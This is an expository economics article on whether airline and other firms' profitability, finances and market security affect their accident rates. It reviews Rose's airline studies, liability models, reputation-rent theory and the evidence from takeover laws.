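# Profitability, market position and safety performance in airlines and other industries

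## What is being asked, and how safety is measured

Since at least the late 1970s, economists have studied whether a firm's finances and market position affect how often it has accidents. Airlines are the best-documented case, but there are also studies of factories, nuclear plants, railways and hospitals. The same question arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence, though no comparable series of accident records exists for them.

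The subject contains three questions, which people often run together:

1. Are firms that earn more safer than firms that earn less?
2. Are firms with market power (the ability to hold prices above the competitive level without losing most customers) safer than firms without it?
3. When a firm gets relief from competition, does it take more care or less?

Evidence about profit is not evidence about market power, because an airline can dominate its home airport and lose money every year, while a small carrier in a crowded market can do very well. Comparing the safety of dominant and small firms also doesn't show how reducing competition would affect safety. Careful firms may be more likely to grow large, in which case protecting a careless firm from its rivals would not make it more careful.

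There are three competing views of how profit and market position affect safety. The first is that profitable firms are safer because they can afford the maintenance, training and new equipment that firms short of money put off. The second is that a market leader with no close rival is safer because it has more to lose from an accident and less reason to hurry. The third, which opposes the second, is that a firm protected from competition grows lax because its customers will stay whether or not it takes care.

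The American debate over airline deregulation shows how easily two separate claims can be confused. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a survey of research on airline safety, describes a favourite argument of those who wanted the government to regulate the industry again. They argued that competition had cut profit margins and that thin margins had forced carriers to cut corners. The first claim is about how competition affects profit, and the second is about how profit affects safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), an earlier statistical study, found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, which bears only on the second claim. Rose cautioned that the result is not an argument for or against deregulation. Judging deregulation would also require knowing how much it changed profits and whether airlines had previously provided too little safety or too much.

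### Economic regulation and safety regulation

For forty years the American government told airlines what they could charge and where they could fly. According to the *Brief History* published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), these powers date from a 1938 act, and the Civil Aeronautics Board held them from 1940. The Board also wrote safety rules at first. In 1958 Congress gave civil aviation safety to a separate agency, which has been called the FAA since 1967.

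The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 ended only economic regulation. It abolished price controls and route certification, and the Board stopped regulating at the end of 1984, but the federal government continued to regulate passenger safety, pilot certification and air traffic control (Library of Congress, 2022). The act, *Public Law 95-504* (U.S. Congress, 1978), directs the Board to treat safety as "the highest priority in air commerce".

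Airline deregulation is a good but imperfect test of how competition affects safety. Competition changed sharply while the safety rules stayed in force, but hundreds of would-be airlines applied for certificates after 1978, and the FAA had to examine each of them with the staff it had. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, address this problem by treating the level of safety as the result of three things: firms' economic incentives, government surveillance, and infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changes the incentives. If safety then falls, part of the fall may come from those new incentives, and only that part is evidence about competition itself. The rest may come from the government's failure to hire enough inspectors or controllers for a busier industry.

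### How a firm chooses its level of safety

In the standard economic model, a firm spends on safety until further spending is no longer worth the money. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. The probability of an accident is 15 percent with no care, 10 percent with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8 percent with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society, although high care would prevent more accidents, and in this sense an industry can have "too much" safety. An injurer who must pay for all the harm faces the same totals and chooses moderate care. An injurer who pays for none of it takes no care. An injurer who bore half of each loss would also take no care, because that would cost 7.5 and moderate care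 would cost 8.

In general form, the firm chooses its safety spending x to minimise

x + p(x)·λ·L

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, L is the total harm that an accident would do, and λ is the share of that harm which the firm itself bears.

To illustrate with invented figures, let x be in millions of dollars, p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x/10), and L = $10 billion. A firm that spends nothing runs a 10 percent risk, and each extra $10 million cuts the remaining risk by about 63 percent. The firm keeps spending until its last dollar reduces the loss it expects to bear by one dollar. This happens where p(x) = 10/(λL), with L also in millions, which gives the following results.

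| Share of harm borne (λ) | Harm that falls on the firm | Safety spending | Probability of an accident | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | about $46 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $1 billion | about $23 million | 1% | $100 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | nothing | 10% | $1 billion |

From the top row to the middle row, the firm saves $23 million and expected harm rises by $90 million, nearly all of which falls on other people. In the bottom row, even the first dollar of safety spending would only just pay for itself, so the firm spends nothing.

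The formula does not include profit, so two firms with the same λ and p(x) should spend the same amount on safety, even if one made a billion dollars last year and the other broke even. Anyone who thinks that rich firms are safer has to explain how money affects safety.

One place is λ, because under limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, a firm cannot pay out more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. If injurers must pay for any accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and above that point care rises with assets. Shavell also imagines an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $10 billion, the utility would be in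 the bottom row of the table.

A firm's finances may also affect safety because it has to pay for safety measures up front. A firm that would gain from spending $46 million on safety may be unable to borrow the money.

Market position can also raise or lower λ. A monopolist's customers cannot go elsewhere after an accident, which lowers λ. But a firm with years of high profits ahead has more to lose if an accident ends them, which raises λ. The model alone does not determine which effect is larger.

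Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* applies nearly the same model to airlines and lists what a crash costs the carrier: the aircraft, lost staff time, compensation, higher insurance premiums, more expensive capital, and passengers who stay away. The loss of passengers seems to be modest. Savage cites American data for 1960 to 1985 in which the airline lost about 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand before passengers came back.

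A safety regulator sets a minimum for x. Where that minimum is higher than the firm would have chosen, profit can affect safety only through how well the firm complies. The model assumes that the firm knows p(x), but Savage doubts that airlines do. A serious accident usually happens only when several defences fail together, and an airline can decide how much to spend on each defence without being able to say what level of safety will result.

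### Why safety is hard to measure

The US federal regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR) defines an accident as an occurrence between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, or the aircraft takes substantial damage. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operations. The classification depends on the outcome rather than the danger, so a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence is an accident, while an engine failure in flight that harms nobody and damages nothing else is an incident.

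Accidents are the better measure because they are hard to hide, but they are rare. Rose's sample of large American carriers had about three per million departures from 1980 to 1986. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 departures a year would have an accident about once every three years on average, and would have none in about three years out of four. An airline twice as dangerous would still have none in more than half of its years. Telling the two apart takes a long time, and chance can make an ordinary airline look terrible. Rose notes that one carrier's two accidents between 1981 and 1985 gave it a rate of more than 51 per million departures, when the next highest rate was 12.5. Early studies mostly found no link between profit and accidents, but they had only about a dozen airlines and a few years of data, so they could easily have missed a real one.

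The problem gets worse as flying gets safer. IATA, the airlines' trade association, puts the worldwide rate at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*.

Sources also disagree on how many accidents there were in 2025. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which covers airliners of all types, lists 101 worldwide. The Foundation reports that ICAO, the United Nations' aviation body, counted 85, four of them fatal, but included only aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms. IATA counted eight fatal events, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. FlightGlobal counted 11 fatal accidents, and Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* lists three. Deaths are an even more erratic measure, since a single Air India crash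 at Ahmedabad accounted for more than half of the 420 in FlightGlobal's count.

Incidents provide more data than accidents because they are far more common (Rose had 87 per million departures), but the counts depend on reporting. Somebody has to decide that a hazard was worth reporting, and the carriers do much of the reporting themselves. A conscientious airline may report more of its lapses than a careless one and so look less safe. Changes in technology can also affect the counts. In the mid-1980s, new air traffic control software began to report automatically when aircraft came too close to each other, and recorded near-collisions appeared to rise whether or not flying had become more dangerous. In Rose's data, international flights had between 1 and 5 percent of the incidents expected of similar domestic flights. Rose suspects that much of this difference is due to non-reporting, which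 was harder for the FAA to detect abroad.

These errors can also work against the hypothesis under test. If struggling airlines under-report incidents, a link between financial trouble and danger will be harder to detect. Still, Moses and Savage think comparisons between carriers based on incident data may be unreliable. They also warn against relying only on accidents, since engine shutdowns and near-collisions could become more frequent for years before a disaster happened to follow.

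Airlines seldom disclose what they spend on safety, so spending is hard to use as a measure in place of outcomes. Savage writes that information on training and maintenance is generally unavailable, and that even safety professionals do not know how closely such inputs track actual safety. Lower spending also need not mean less care, because newer jets need less maintenance than old ones. Researchers therefore usually relate a firm's finances directly to its later accidents, without measuring spending, and infer that something like spending connects the two.

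### Separating cause from coincidence

If one airline always earns more than another and always has fewer accidents, profit may be the reason, but so may easier routes or managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents. Fixed effects, a statistical method, address this by comparing each firm with its own average. They test whether an airline has fewer accidents after its good years than after its bad ones, and they remove the effect of anything about the firm that stays constant. In Rose's data, for instance, Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere. Comparing each carrier with itself removes that difference without the need to measure the weather. Fixed effects for each year remove the effect of changes common to all carriers, such as better aircraft.

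The method discards much of the variation in the data, and accident data are sparse to begin with. It also does not rule out some other explanations. A new management team may improve both profits and safety. Accidents also cost money, so low profit may be the result of a crash. For that reason, Rose compares accidents in one year with the previous year's operating margin, which is operating profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue.

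Studies of reforms usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the reform affected with the change in a group it did not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country opens half of its railways to competition. The accident rate falls from 6 to 4 on that half and from 6 to 3 on the other. A before-and-after comparison would attribute a fall of 2 to competition. Difference-in-differences would attribute a rise of 1 to it, assuming that the rates on both halves would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

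Congress deregulated the whole American interstate airline industry at once, leaving no regulated interstate airlines for comparison. Rose compared accident rates after 1978 with a trend line drawn through the years 1955 to 1977 and found that they stayed close to it. A trend line is a weaker standard than a group of airlines that were still regulated, because other events after 1978 could also have affected accident rates, such as the FAA's firing of about 11,400 striking air traffic controllers in August 1981.

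## The view that profitable firms can afford to be safe

Two arguments support the view that profit makes firms safer. A firm short of cash may be unable to pay for precautions that would save it money in the long run. A firm close to bankruptcy may not want those precautions, because others would bear most of the loss from an accident.

### Firms that cannot raise the money

*Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) explains that with perfect capital markets, a firm's investment would not depend on its finances, because outside money would be a perfect substitute for the firm's own. An airline that lost money last year could still borrow for any training programme worth having. But the paper found that investment follows cash flow more closely in the firms that its model identifies as most likely to have trouble raising money elsewhere. The paper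 covers business investment in general, and the argument for safety extends its finding to safety spending.

Safety is especially hard to borrow for. A new aircraft earns fares, and a lender can repossess it. Extra simulator training for pilots provides no collateral, and its return is preventing an accident, perhaps years later, that nobody can identify even afterwards.

An airline in a bad year cannot stop buying fuel or paying its crews without cancelling the flights that bring in its revenue, but it can keep an old aeroplane for another two years, inspect less often where the rules allow, or hire less experienced pilots. These cuts will almost certainly not change next month's accident count, since even a doubled risk usually produces no accident. A manager trying to keep the company solvent until spring may make all of them, fully intending to reverse them later.

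The invented example used earlier shows roughly how much a shortage of money can cost a firm. A firm that would bear the whole $10 billion loss wants to spend $46 million on safety, which leaves a 0.1 percent chance of an accident. If it can find only $20 million, the chance rises to about 1.4 percent, and the expected loss rises from $10 million to $135 million. One more dollar of safety spending would reduce the expected loss by $13.50, but the firm doesn't have the money. In this case, higher profit would lead the firm to spend more on safety even if its motives stayed the same.

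A return of 13 to 1 would attract a lender who could check the figure. But an airline will have trouble proving that return to a bank if it does not know its own accident probability.

A more serious objection is that cutting corners may cost even a hard-up airline more than it saves. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) lists several groups with reason to punish the airline. Insurers base their premiums on risk, so an airline that saves on maintenance may lose the savings to higher premiums. Passengers may go elsewhere. Pilots and cabin crew, who fly more than anyone, may resist the cuts or demand higher pay for the danger, though Rose adds that they may put up with it to keep their jobs if the airline already pays more than they could earn at other employers. But these groups can react only to what they know, and an airline usually knows more about its own maintenance than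 they do.

### Firms that would not pay for the damage

The second mechanism concerns what a firm stands to lose. If its assets are A and an accident does harm L, it pays whichever is smaller, and so it minimises

x + p(x)·min(L, A)

where x is again safety spending and p(x) the probability of an accident. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem in its simplest form. With the same invented figures as before, the firm stops spending where p(x) = 10/A, with A in millions of dollars. For assets between $100 million and $10 billion, that means spending 10·ln(A/100) million.

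| Firm's assets | Safety spending | Probability of an accident | Expected harm to everyone | Damages the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | about $39 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | about $30 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| $500 million | about $16 million | 2% | $200 million | $10 million |
| $200 million | about $7 million | 5% | $500 million | $10 million |
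| $100 million | nothing | 10% | $1 billion | $10 million |

The last column is constant only because of the function chosen for p(x), but it makes the point rather well. All five firms expect to pay the same damages, while the harm they can expect to do rises fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom. (The calculation ignores the fact that money spent on safety is no longer there to lose. Shavell leaves this out too, as unimportant, and putting it in would change each figure for spending by less than $1 million.)

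The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm must pay for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. This gives it a stronger incentive to be careful, because full care removes its liability. Full care costs $46 million in the example. The firm with $5 billion would otherwise spend $39 million on care and expect to pay $10 million in damages, so it now prefers full care. The firm with $2 billion faces a total of only $40 million if it takes less care, so it still prefers to do that. Firms switch to full care once their assets reach about $3.7 billion, well below the $10 billion of possible harm. Shavell proves that, in general, injurers under a negligence rule begin to take proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might do, although the poorest firms take too little care under either rule.

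Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell points out that if someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne. The government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, compulsory insurance can make firms less careful. A utility worth $200 million that holds a $1 billion policy, for example, may skip inspections it would have paid for when its own $200 million was at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can also keep some firms with few assets out of the activity when it would be better to let them in.

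The owners of a firm that is already failing have an even stronger motive to take risks. Suppose an airline owes $500 million at the end of the year and will have $480 million if it maintains its aircraft properly. The creditors then take everything and the owners get nothing. If the airline skips $40 million of maintenance, it ends the year with $520 million, and the owners keep $20 million unless there is an accident. If skipping the work raises the probability of a $2 billion accident from 1 percent to 5 percent, the owners have a 95 percent chance of keeping $20 million, and otherwise get nothing, as they would have with proper maintenance. Skipping the work saves $40 million but raises expected harm by $80 million.

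Creditors may step in before that point. Bulow and Shoven (1978), in *Forced Bankruptcy*, model the conflict among stockholders, bondholders and banks over whether a troubled firm gets the money to continue. They show that the outcome depends a good deal on how liquid the firm's assets are and when its debts fall due. An airline that can sell its aircraft easily and has no debts due soon may therefore survive losses that would put another out of business.

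A failing airline also has reasons to be careful. Rose argues that if bankruptcy is itself expensive, firms will avoid anything that makes it more likely. Failing airlines often merge instead of being liquidated, and an airline that has just had a crash is worth less to a buyer. Rose concludes that we cannot tell from theory alone whether financial trouble makes airlines more or less safe.

The most direct test of limited liability comes from oil drilling. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy insurance against damage beyond their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on each company's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that environmental outcomes among small firms improved substantially and that these firms produced less. Most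 of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The law did not make small drillers richer, and the premiums probably made them poorer. The results therefore strongly support the idea that firms take less care when they can avoid paying for the damage they cause, but they are not evidence that profit makes firms safer.

Some of the danger at a poor firm may come from assets that richer firms no longer wanted. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked hundreds of thousands of oil well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and after a transfer a well was less likely to be plugged (sealed to prevent leaks). Old aircraft could pass to poorer airlines in the same way, which is another reason to be wary of simply comparing rich airlines with poor ones.

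### Rose's first results

In her 1987 paper, Rose used American data for 1956 to 1984 to test whether airlines had more accidents after years in which the whole industry did badly, as one might expect if low profits lead them to skimp on safety. She found no such pattern. Higher industry-wide margins were followed by slightly more accidents the next year, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

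This is a weak test because it uses only 29 years of data and relies on an industry average. The average margin may look healthy even when one carrier is thriving and another is failing.

Rose therefore examined the records of 31 individual carriers from 1955 to 1983, with mixed results. She sorted the carriers into high-profit and low-profit groups for each of six periods. The high-profit group had significantly fewer accidents per departure in 1965–69 and 1980–83, but significantly more in 1955–59. The other three periods showed no significant difference. When she controlled for factors such as flight length and experience, higher margins tended to go with fewer accidents, but the estimate was often indistinguishable from zero. For local service airlines, the estimate linked higher margins to more accidents.

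Rose's maintenance figures count against the view that poor airlines have accidents because they save on maintenance. In five of the six periods, the carriers that spent less on maintenance per mile had significantly fewer accidents, at half to two-thirds the rate of the others. Rose suggests that international carriers spent more on maintenance and also had higher accident rates, and that the age or type of aircraft may have raised both. But her regressions controlled for international flying, and the basic version still associated higher maintenance spending with more accidents. Her data therefore do not show the link between higher spending and fewer accidents on which the financing argument depends.

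### The 1990 study

Rose's later and better-known study covers 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, with 726 yearly observations. Eleven of the airlines left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers, and nine entered interstate service after 1978. The average airline had about 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal accident about every six years.

The new study also used a more suitable method. Her 1987 regressions took the logarithm of each carrier's accident rate, which is a problem for an airline with no accidents, since zero has no logarithm. In 1990 she used a Poisson model instead. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of no events, one event, two events and so on when there are very many occasions for an event and it is very unlikely on each. Flights and accidents fit this description well. The model is

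expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b·m + c·z)

where a is an effect for the year, m is the carrier's operating margin in the previous year, and z stands for the other things that might affect its risk. The coefficient b is the one of interest. If it is negative, a carrier that earned more last year should expect fewer accidents per departure this year.

Rose controlled for the average length of a carrier's flights, its accumulated flying experience, the share of its departures that were international, and whether it was an Alaskan airline. An increase of 350 miles in average flight length was associated with 27.9 percent more accidents per departure, and foreign flights carried about 35 percent more risk than domestic ones. If Rose had left these factors out, a carrier whose profitable routes happened to be short and domestic could have seemed safer because it was carefully managed.

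Rose estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin one standard deviation higher (7.6 percentage points in her sample) is therefore associated with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a carrier with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. An airline with 100,000 departures a year would avoid one accident every 40 years.

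The effect is modest, and the estimate is rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the same rise in margin runs from 14 percent fewer accidents to very slightly more. The effect on fatal accidents may be larger. In her 1991 survey, Rose reports that a 5-point rise in margin is associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents of all kinds and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones, although the second figure is less certain because fatal accidents are so rare. She also cites an unpublished study by William Evans of 105 carriers between 1970 and 1987, which produced almost the same estimate for all accidents. However, Evans used the margin from the same year as the accidents, and an accident can itself lower that year's margin.

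The result is more persuasive because b became larger and more precise when Rose added carrier fixed effects, which compare each airline with itself over time. If the link existed only because some managers are good at both making profits and preventing accidents, b should have moved towards zero.

The same test counts against another explanation, that some airlines charge a premium for safety. Their high margins would then be partly a return on past safety spending, and airlines with higher margins would have fewer accidents even if this year's profit had no effect on next year's risk. Comparing each airline with its own record should largely remove that correlation too. A change of management could still affect both margins and accidents, so the test does not prove that profit is the cause, but Rose is right that it supports a causal reading.

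### Small carriers and large ones

The estimate of b varies with airline size, which the average does not show. Rose divided her sample into 15 small carriers, with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, 14 medium ones, and six large ones, with more than 225,000 (American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir). She estimated b separately for each group. Standard errors are in brackets.

| What was counted | Small carriers | Medium carriers | Large carriers |
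|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, with a time trend | −2.044 (1.192) | −0.436 (0.695) | 0.165 (0.732) |
| Accidents, each carrier compared with itself | −2.777 (0.943) | −1.803 (0.637) | −0.685 (0.580) |
| Reported incidents, each carrier compared with itself | −4.187 (0.462) | −2.719 (0.160) | 0.730 (0.138) |

If an airline's margin falls by 10 points, from 5 percent to −5 percent, a small carrier's expected accidents in the first row are multiplied by exp(0.2044), a rise of about 23 percent. A large carrier's expected accidents fall by less than 2 percent, effectively no change. In the second row, expected accidents rise by 32 percent for the small carrier and 7 percent for the large one.

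Small carriers fly so little that a 23 percent rise in their accident rate adds few accidents. An airline with 50,000 departures a year and the average accident rate of the early 1980s would have one extra accident about every 26 years, which is too seldom for passengers or the airline to notice.

The accident data do not firmly establish that size matters. Rose tested whether the three groups differed and could not reject the possibility that they were alike. In the version she tested, chance would produce differences this large nearly a quarter of the time if the groups were alike. There were also only six large carriers, and the estimates for them are imprecise enough to allow for a moderate effect of profit, so Rose did not prove that large airlines are immune to financial pressure.

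The evidence for a real difference comes from the incident data, which cover 26 carriers from 1981 to 1986 and let Rose firmly reject the idea that the groups were alike. For small carriers, a rise of one percentage point in margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, depending on which other financial measures she included. For large carriers, higher margins went with *more* reported incidents.

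Money seems unlikely to make a large airline more dangerous. A more natural explanation is that an airline with money to spare reports incidents more diligently. Rose points out that, for small and medium carriers, this bias would hide the effect she found rather than create it. For large carriers, it could explain the whole result. The incident data are therefore weak evidence on whether large airlines are safer when they are more profitable.

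Rose offers three reasons why finances might affect safety less at a large airline. First, outsiders know more about it. A carrier with hundreds of thousands of flights a year soon builds up an informative safety record, and its size gives outsiders more reason to study that record. Second, it can borrow more easily or draw on deeper reserves. Third, the FAA may watch it more closely and leave it less freedom to cut back on safety. The second reason is again the financing constraint. The other two concern whether anyone would catch an airline that skimped on safety, and they suggest that good inspection could protect passengers in a carrier's financially bad years.

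None of the three has much to do with market position. Rose sorted the airlines by how often they flew, and an airline can fly often without being able to raise its prices.

The split by size may also help explain why earlier researchers found no effect. They had mostly studied the trunk carriers, the big established airlines, where the effect is weakest if it exists at all. Rose's own sample leaves out commuter airlines, because there were no reliable financial data for them. Her "small" carriers were still among the larger airlines in the country. She suspects that commuter airlines are more sensitive to financial pressure than any carrier she studied, but her evidence was anecdotal.

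Rose's results fit both of the mechanisms described above, and she says she cannot tell from her data which is responsible. Operating margin is a poor way to separate them, since it tends to move with an airline's cash, its ability to borrow and its distance from bankruptcy all at once. In the incident data she also tried two more specific measures. Interest coverage is a firm's earnings relative to the interest it has to pay, and working capital is its short-term assets minus its short-term debts. If shortage of cash or fear of bankruptcy were the cause, small carriers that scored well on these measures should have had fewer incidents, but they reported more. Rose calls this difficult to interpret, and it may be another quirk of reporting. The evidence for a link between profit and safety is therefore better than the evidence for either explanation of it.

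Rose concluded that if the FAA has a few inspectors to spare, it should consider sending them to the smaller airlines that are losing money. This conclusion does not depend on the explanation or on any view of deregulation.

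## Two opposed views of a firm that is secure in its market

Rose's evidence on profit and size does not show how market position affects safety. A secure market leader is a firm with the largest share of its market and no rival likely to displace it soon. Economists disagree about whether such a firm takes more or less care than a firm under pressure.

### Why a secure firm might take more care

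The simplest argument comes from critics of airline deregulation, who objected to price competition. Moses and Savage cite the academics Frederick Thayer and Paul Dempsey and the writer John Nance among these critics. If one airline spends less on maintenance and lowers its fares, passengers who cannot see the difference in maintenance will buy the cheaper ticket, and its rivals must then cut costs too. An airline that can keep its fares up does not face this pressure.

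Such an airline can afford safety, but it still needs a reason to pay for it. Klein and Leffler (1981) offer one in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They imagine a firm that promises a quality its customers cannot check before they buy. No court will enforce the promise, and the managers care only about money. The customers all talk to each other, so a firm that cheats once can never again charge the price of the better product.

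Even this threat fails if competition has driven the price down to cost. Future sales then earn the firm no more than it could make elsewhere, so losing them costs it nothing. It will cheat, customers will expect it to, and they will pay only for the minimum quality they can check.

Honesty pays only if the firm earns a rent, meaning more than it could earn by taking its resources elsewhere. If R is the yearly rent, r the interest rate and G the one-time gain from cheating, the firm keeps its promise as long as

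R / r > G

Suppose an airline could save $50 million by skipping an overhaul of its fleet, but its passengers would find out and desert it. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a rent of $10 million a year forever is worth $100 million today, so the airline does the overhaul. A rent of $4 million a year is worth only $40 million, so it skips the work. At $5 million a year, the rent is worth exactly what the airline would save. Klein and Leffler compare the extra that customers pay to "protection money".

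How long the rent will last matters as much as its size, so a secure position could make a firm careful when a single good year would not. If the airline expects a rival to take over its market in five years, its $10 million a year is worth about $38 million, and it skips the overhaul. The overhaul is worth doing only if the airline expects to keep its position for at least eight years.

In the extreme case, the firm and its customers both know when it will close. Klein and Leffler show that no price is then high enough to keep the firm from cheating on quality. The firm will cheat in its last year because it has no later sales to lose. Customers who foresee this will pay only for minimum quality that year, so the firm also has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If nobody knows the closing date, a high price may still prevent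 cheating.

A higher interest rate reduces the present value of future profits, much as a shorter future does. At 25 percent, a profit of $10 million a year forever is worth only $40 million today. A financially distressed airline that has to borrow at such rates may therefore cut corners on safety even though its market position is as secure as ever.

A growing firm can have more at stake, relative to what it could gain by cheating, than a larger firm. Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller price premium to stay honest, because its future sales are large compared with the sales on which it could cheat today. A small airline that expects to triple in size may therefore protect its reputation more closely than a dominant airline in a shrinking market.

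The argument is also not a case for monopoly, because it holds for firms with many rivals. A price above cost attracts new firms. They cannot win customers by charging less, because customers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Instead, they spend money on things that would become worthless if they cheated, such as an advertising campaign or a shop fitted out in the firm's style. This continues until the price premium gives only a normal return on that spending. Each firm then has many rivals and no excess profit, but it still has a lot to lose. By this reasoning, an airline that has spent decades on its name has good reason to protect it, whether it has one competitor or ten, and much more reason than an airline with a new name and rented aircraft.

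Klein and Leffler come closest to the critics of deregulation in a footnote about government standards. A regulator may find its rules hard to enforce unless firms have something to lose, and limits on entry or minimum prices can give them that. For example, an inspector's threat to revoke an airline's certificate will worry a profitable carrier more than one that barely breaks even. But the footnote also mentions a bond that the firm forfeits if it breaks the rules, which would give it something to lose without shielding it from competition.

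The model also assumes that customers always discover cheating, but airline passengers seldom do. Suppose cutting corners saves the airline $5 million a year, with a 2 percent chance each year that passengers find out and leave for good. Until they do, the airline collects its $10 million rent plus the $5 million saving. At 10 percent interest, that is worth 15/(0.10 + 0.02) = $125 million, against $100 million for staying honest. Cutting corners remains more profitable unless the rent reaches $25 million a year. So where customers are slow to notice cheating, a firm may need a very profitable position before the risk of losing it is enough to keep the firm honest.

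Writers on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for years with very few serious failures, make a different argument for security. The best-known examples of such organisations are air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. These writers hold that safe operation needs spare resources, such as a second person to check the first one's work, time for training, and enough room in the schedule to stop when something looks wrong. A secure firm can afford to keep these resources, which a firm in a price war may see as waste.

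The examples fit the argument, since neither air traffic control nor the navy has to compete for customers. But the researchers chose these organisations because they had good records. To learn whether security makes organisations safe, they would also have needed to study secure organisations with bad records.

### Why a secure firm might take less care

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life," meaning that a monopolist may take part of its gains as ease instead of money. Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that without competitive pressure, firms have higher costs than they need to. Richard Cyert and James March called resources beyond what a firm needs to keep running "slack" and observed that firms build it up in good times and draw on it in bad ones.

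Slack includes the spare resources that writers on high reliability want organisations to have. The two sides largely agree that a secure firm will have more slack, but they disagree about what its managers will do with it. Managers may hire more mechanics, hire more executives, or stop checking whether the existing mechanics are doing their work.

Much safety work is also unpleasant. Someone has to ground an aircraft on a holiday weekend, or tell a senior pilot that he needs retraining. A manager who wants a quiet life will put off such tasks, and in a secure firm he can put them off for longer. But a crash would end his quiet life, which gives him a reason to do them. The theory therefore predicts neglect most clearly where the work is unpleasant now and any resulting accident would probably happen after he retires.

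Formal models have not settled whether competition reduces slack. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, recount that it does in Oliver Hart's 1983 model, that David Scharfstein showed in 1988 how easily this result could be reversed, and that later models have mostly given ambiguous answers.

The best evidence concerns managers who gained protection from investors. In the 1980s, corporate raiders bought companies with borrowed money, replaced the management and sold some of the assets to repay the debt. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that blocked such sales and mergers for three to five years unless the company's board had agreed before the raider built up its stake. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) uses these laws to study how managers behave when they have less reason to fear for their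 jobs.

In the United States, a state's takeover law covers the companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. One factory in New York might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware, and another to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection from takeovers, although both factories faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan made comparisons of this kind, a form of difference-in-differences, using 224,188 yearly observations of manufacturing plants between 1976 and 1995.

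| Outcome | Change after a company gained protection |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1 percent |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4 percent |
| Plants closed or sold each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from an average of 9 percent |
| Plants built or bought each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from an average of 6 to 7 percent |
| Capital spending at existing plants | No clear change |
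| Size of the firm | No clear change |
| Productivity | Down |
| Return on capital | Down nearly 1 percent |

These managers didn't expand their firms, although many economists had expected unsupervised managers to build empires. They seem to have avoided difficult decisions. Closing a plant means layoffs and a fight with the union, and opening one means finding a good project and perhaps upsetting the other managers. Paying higher wages may also have helped them avoid conflict with workers.

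The timing supports the view that the laws caused these changes, since wages did not rise and closures did not fall until the laws passed. Wider economic trends are also less likely to explain both the laws and the results, because a single worried company often lobbied for the law. In Arizona, Greyhound's executives practically wrote it.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's study has two weaknesses. First, earlier researchers disagreed about whether the laws reduced takeovers at all. One study found that takeover attempts rose 48 percent less in states with such laws, while another found little effect. Second, the comparison group includes companies that had gained protection in earlier years. The effects on wages and closures grew over time, so those companies were still changing, which may have distorted the estimates.

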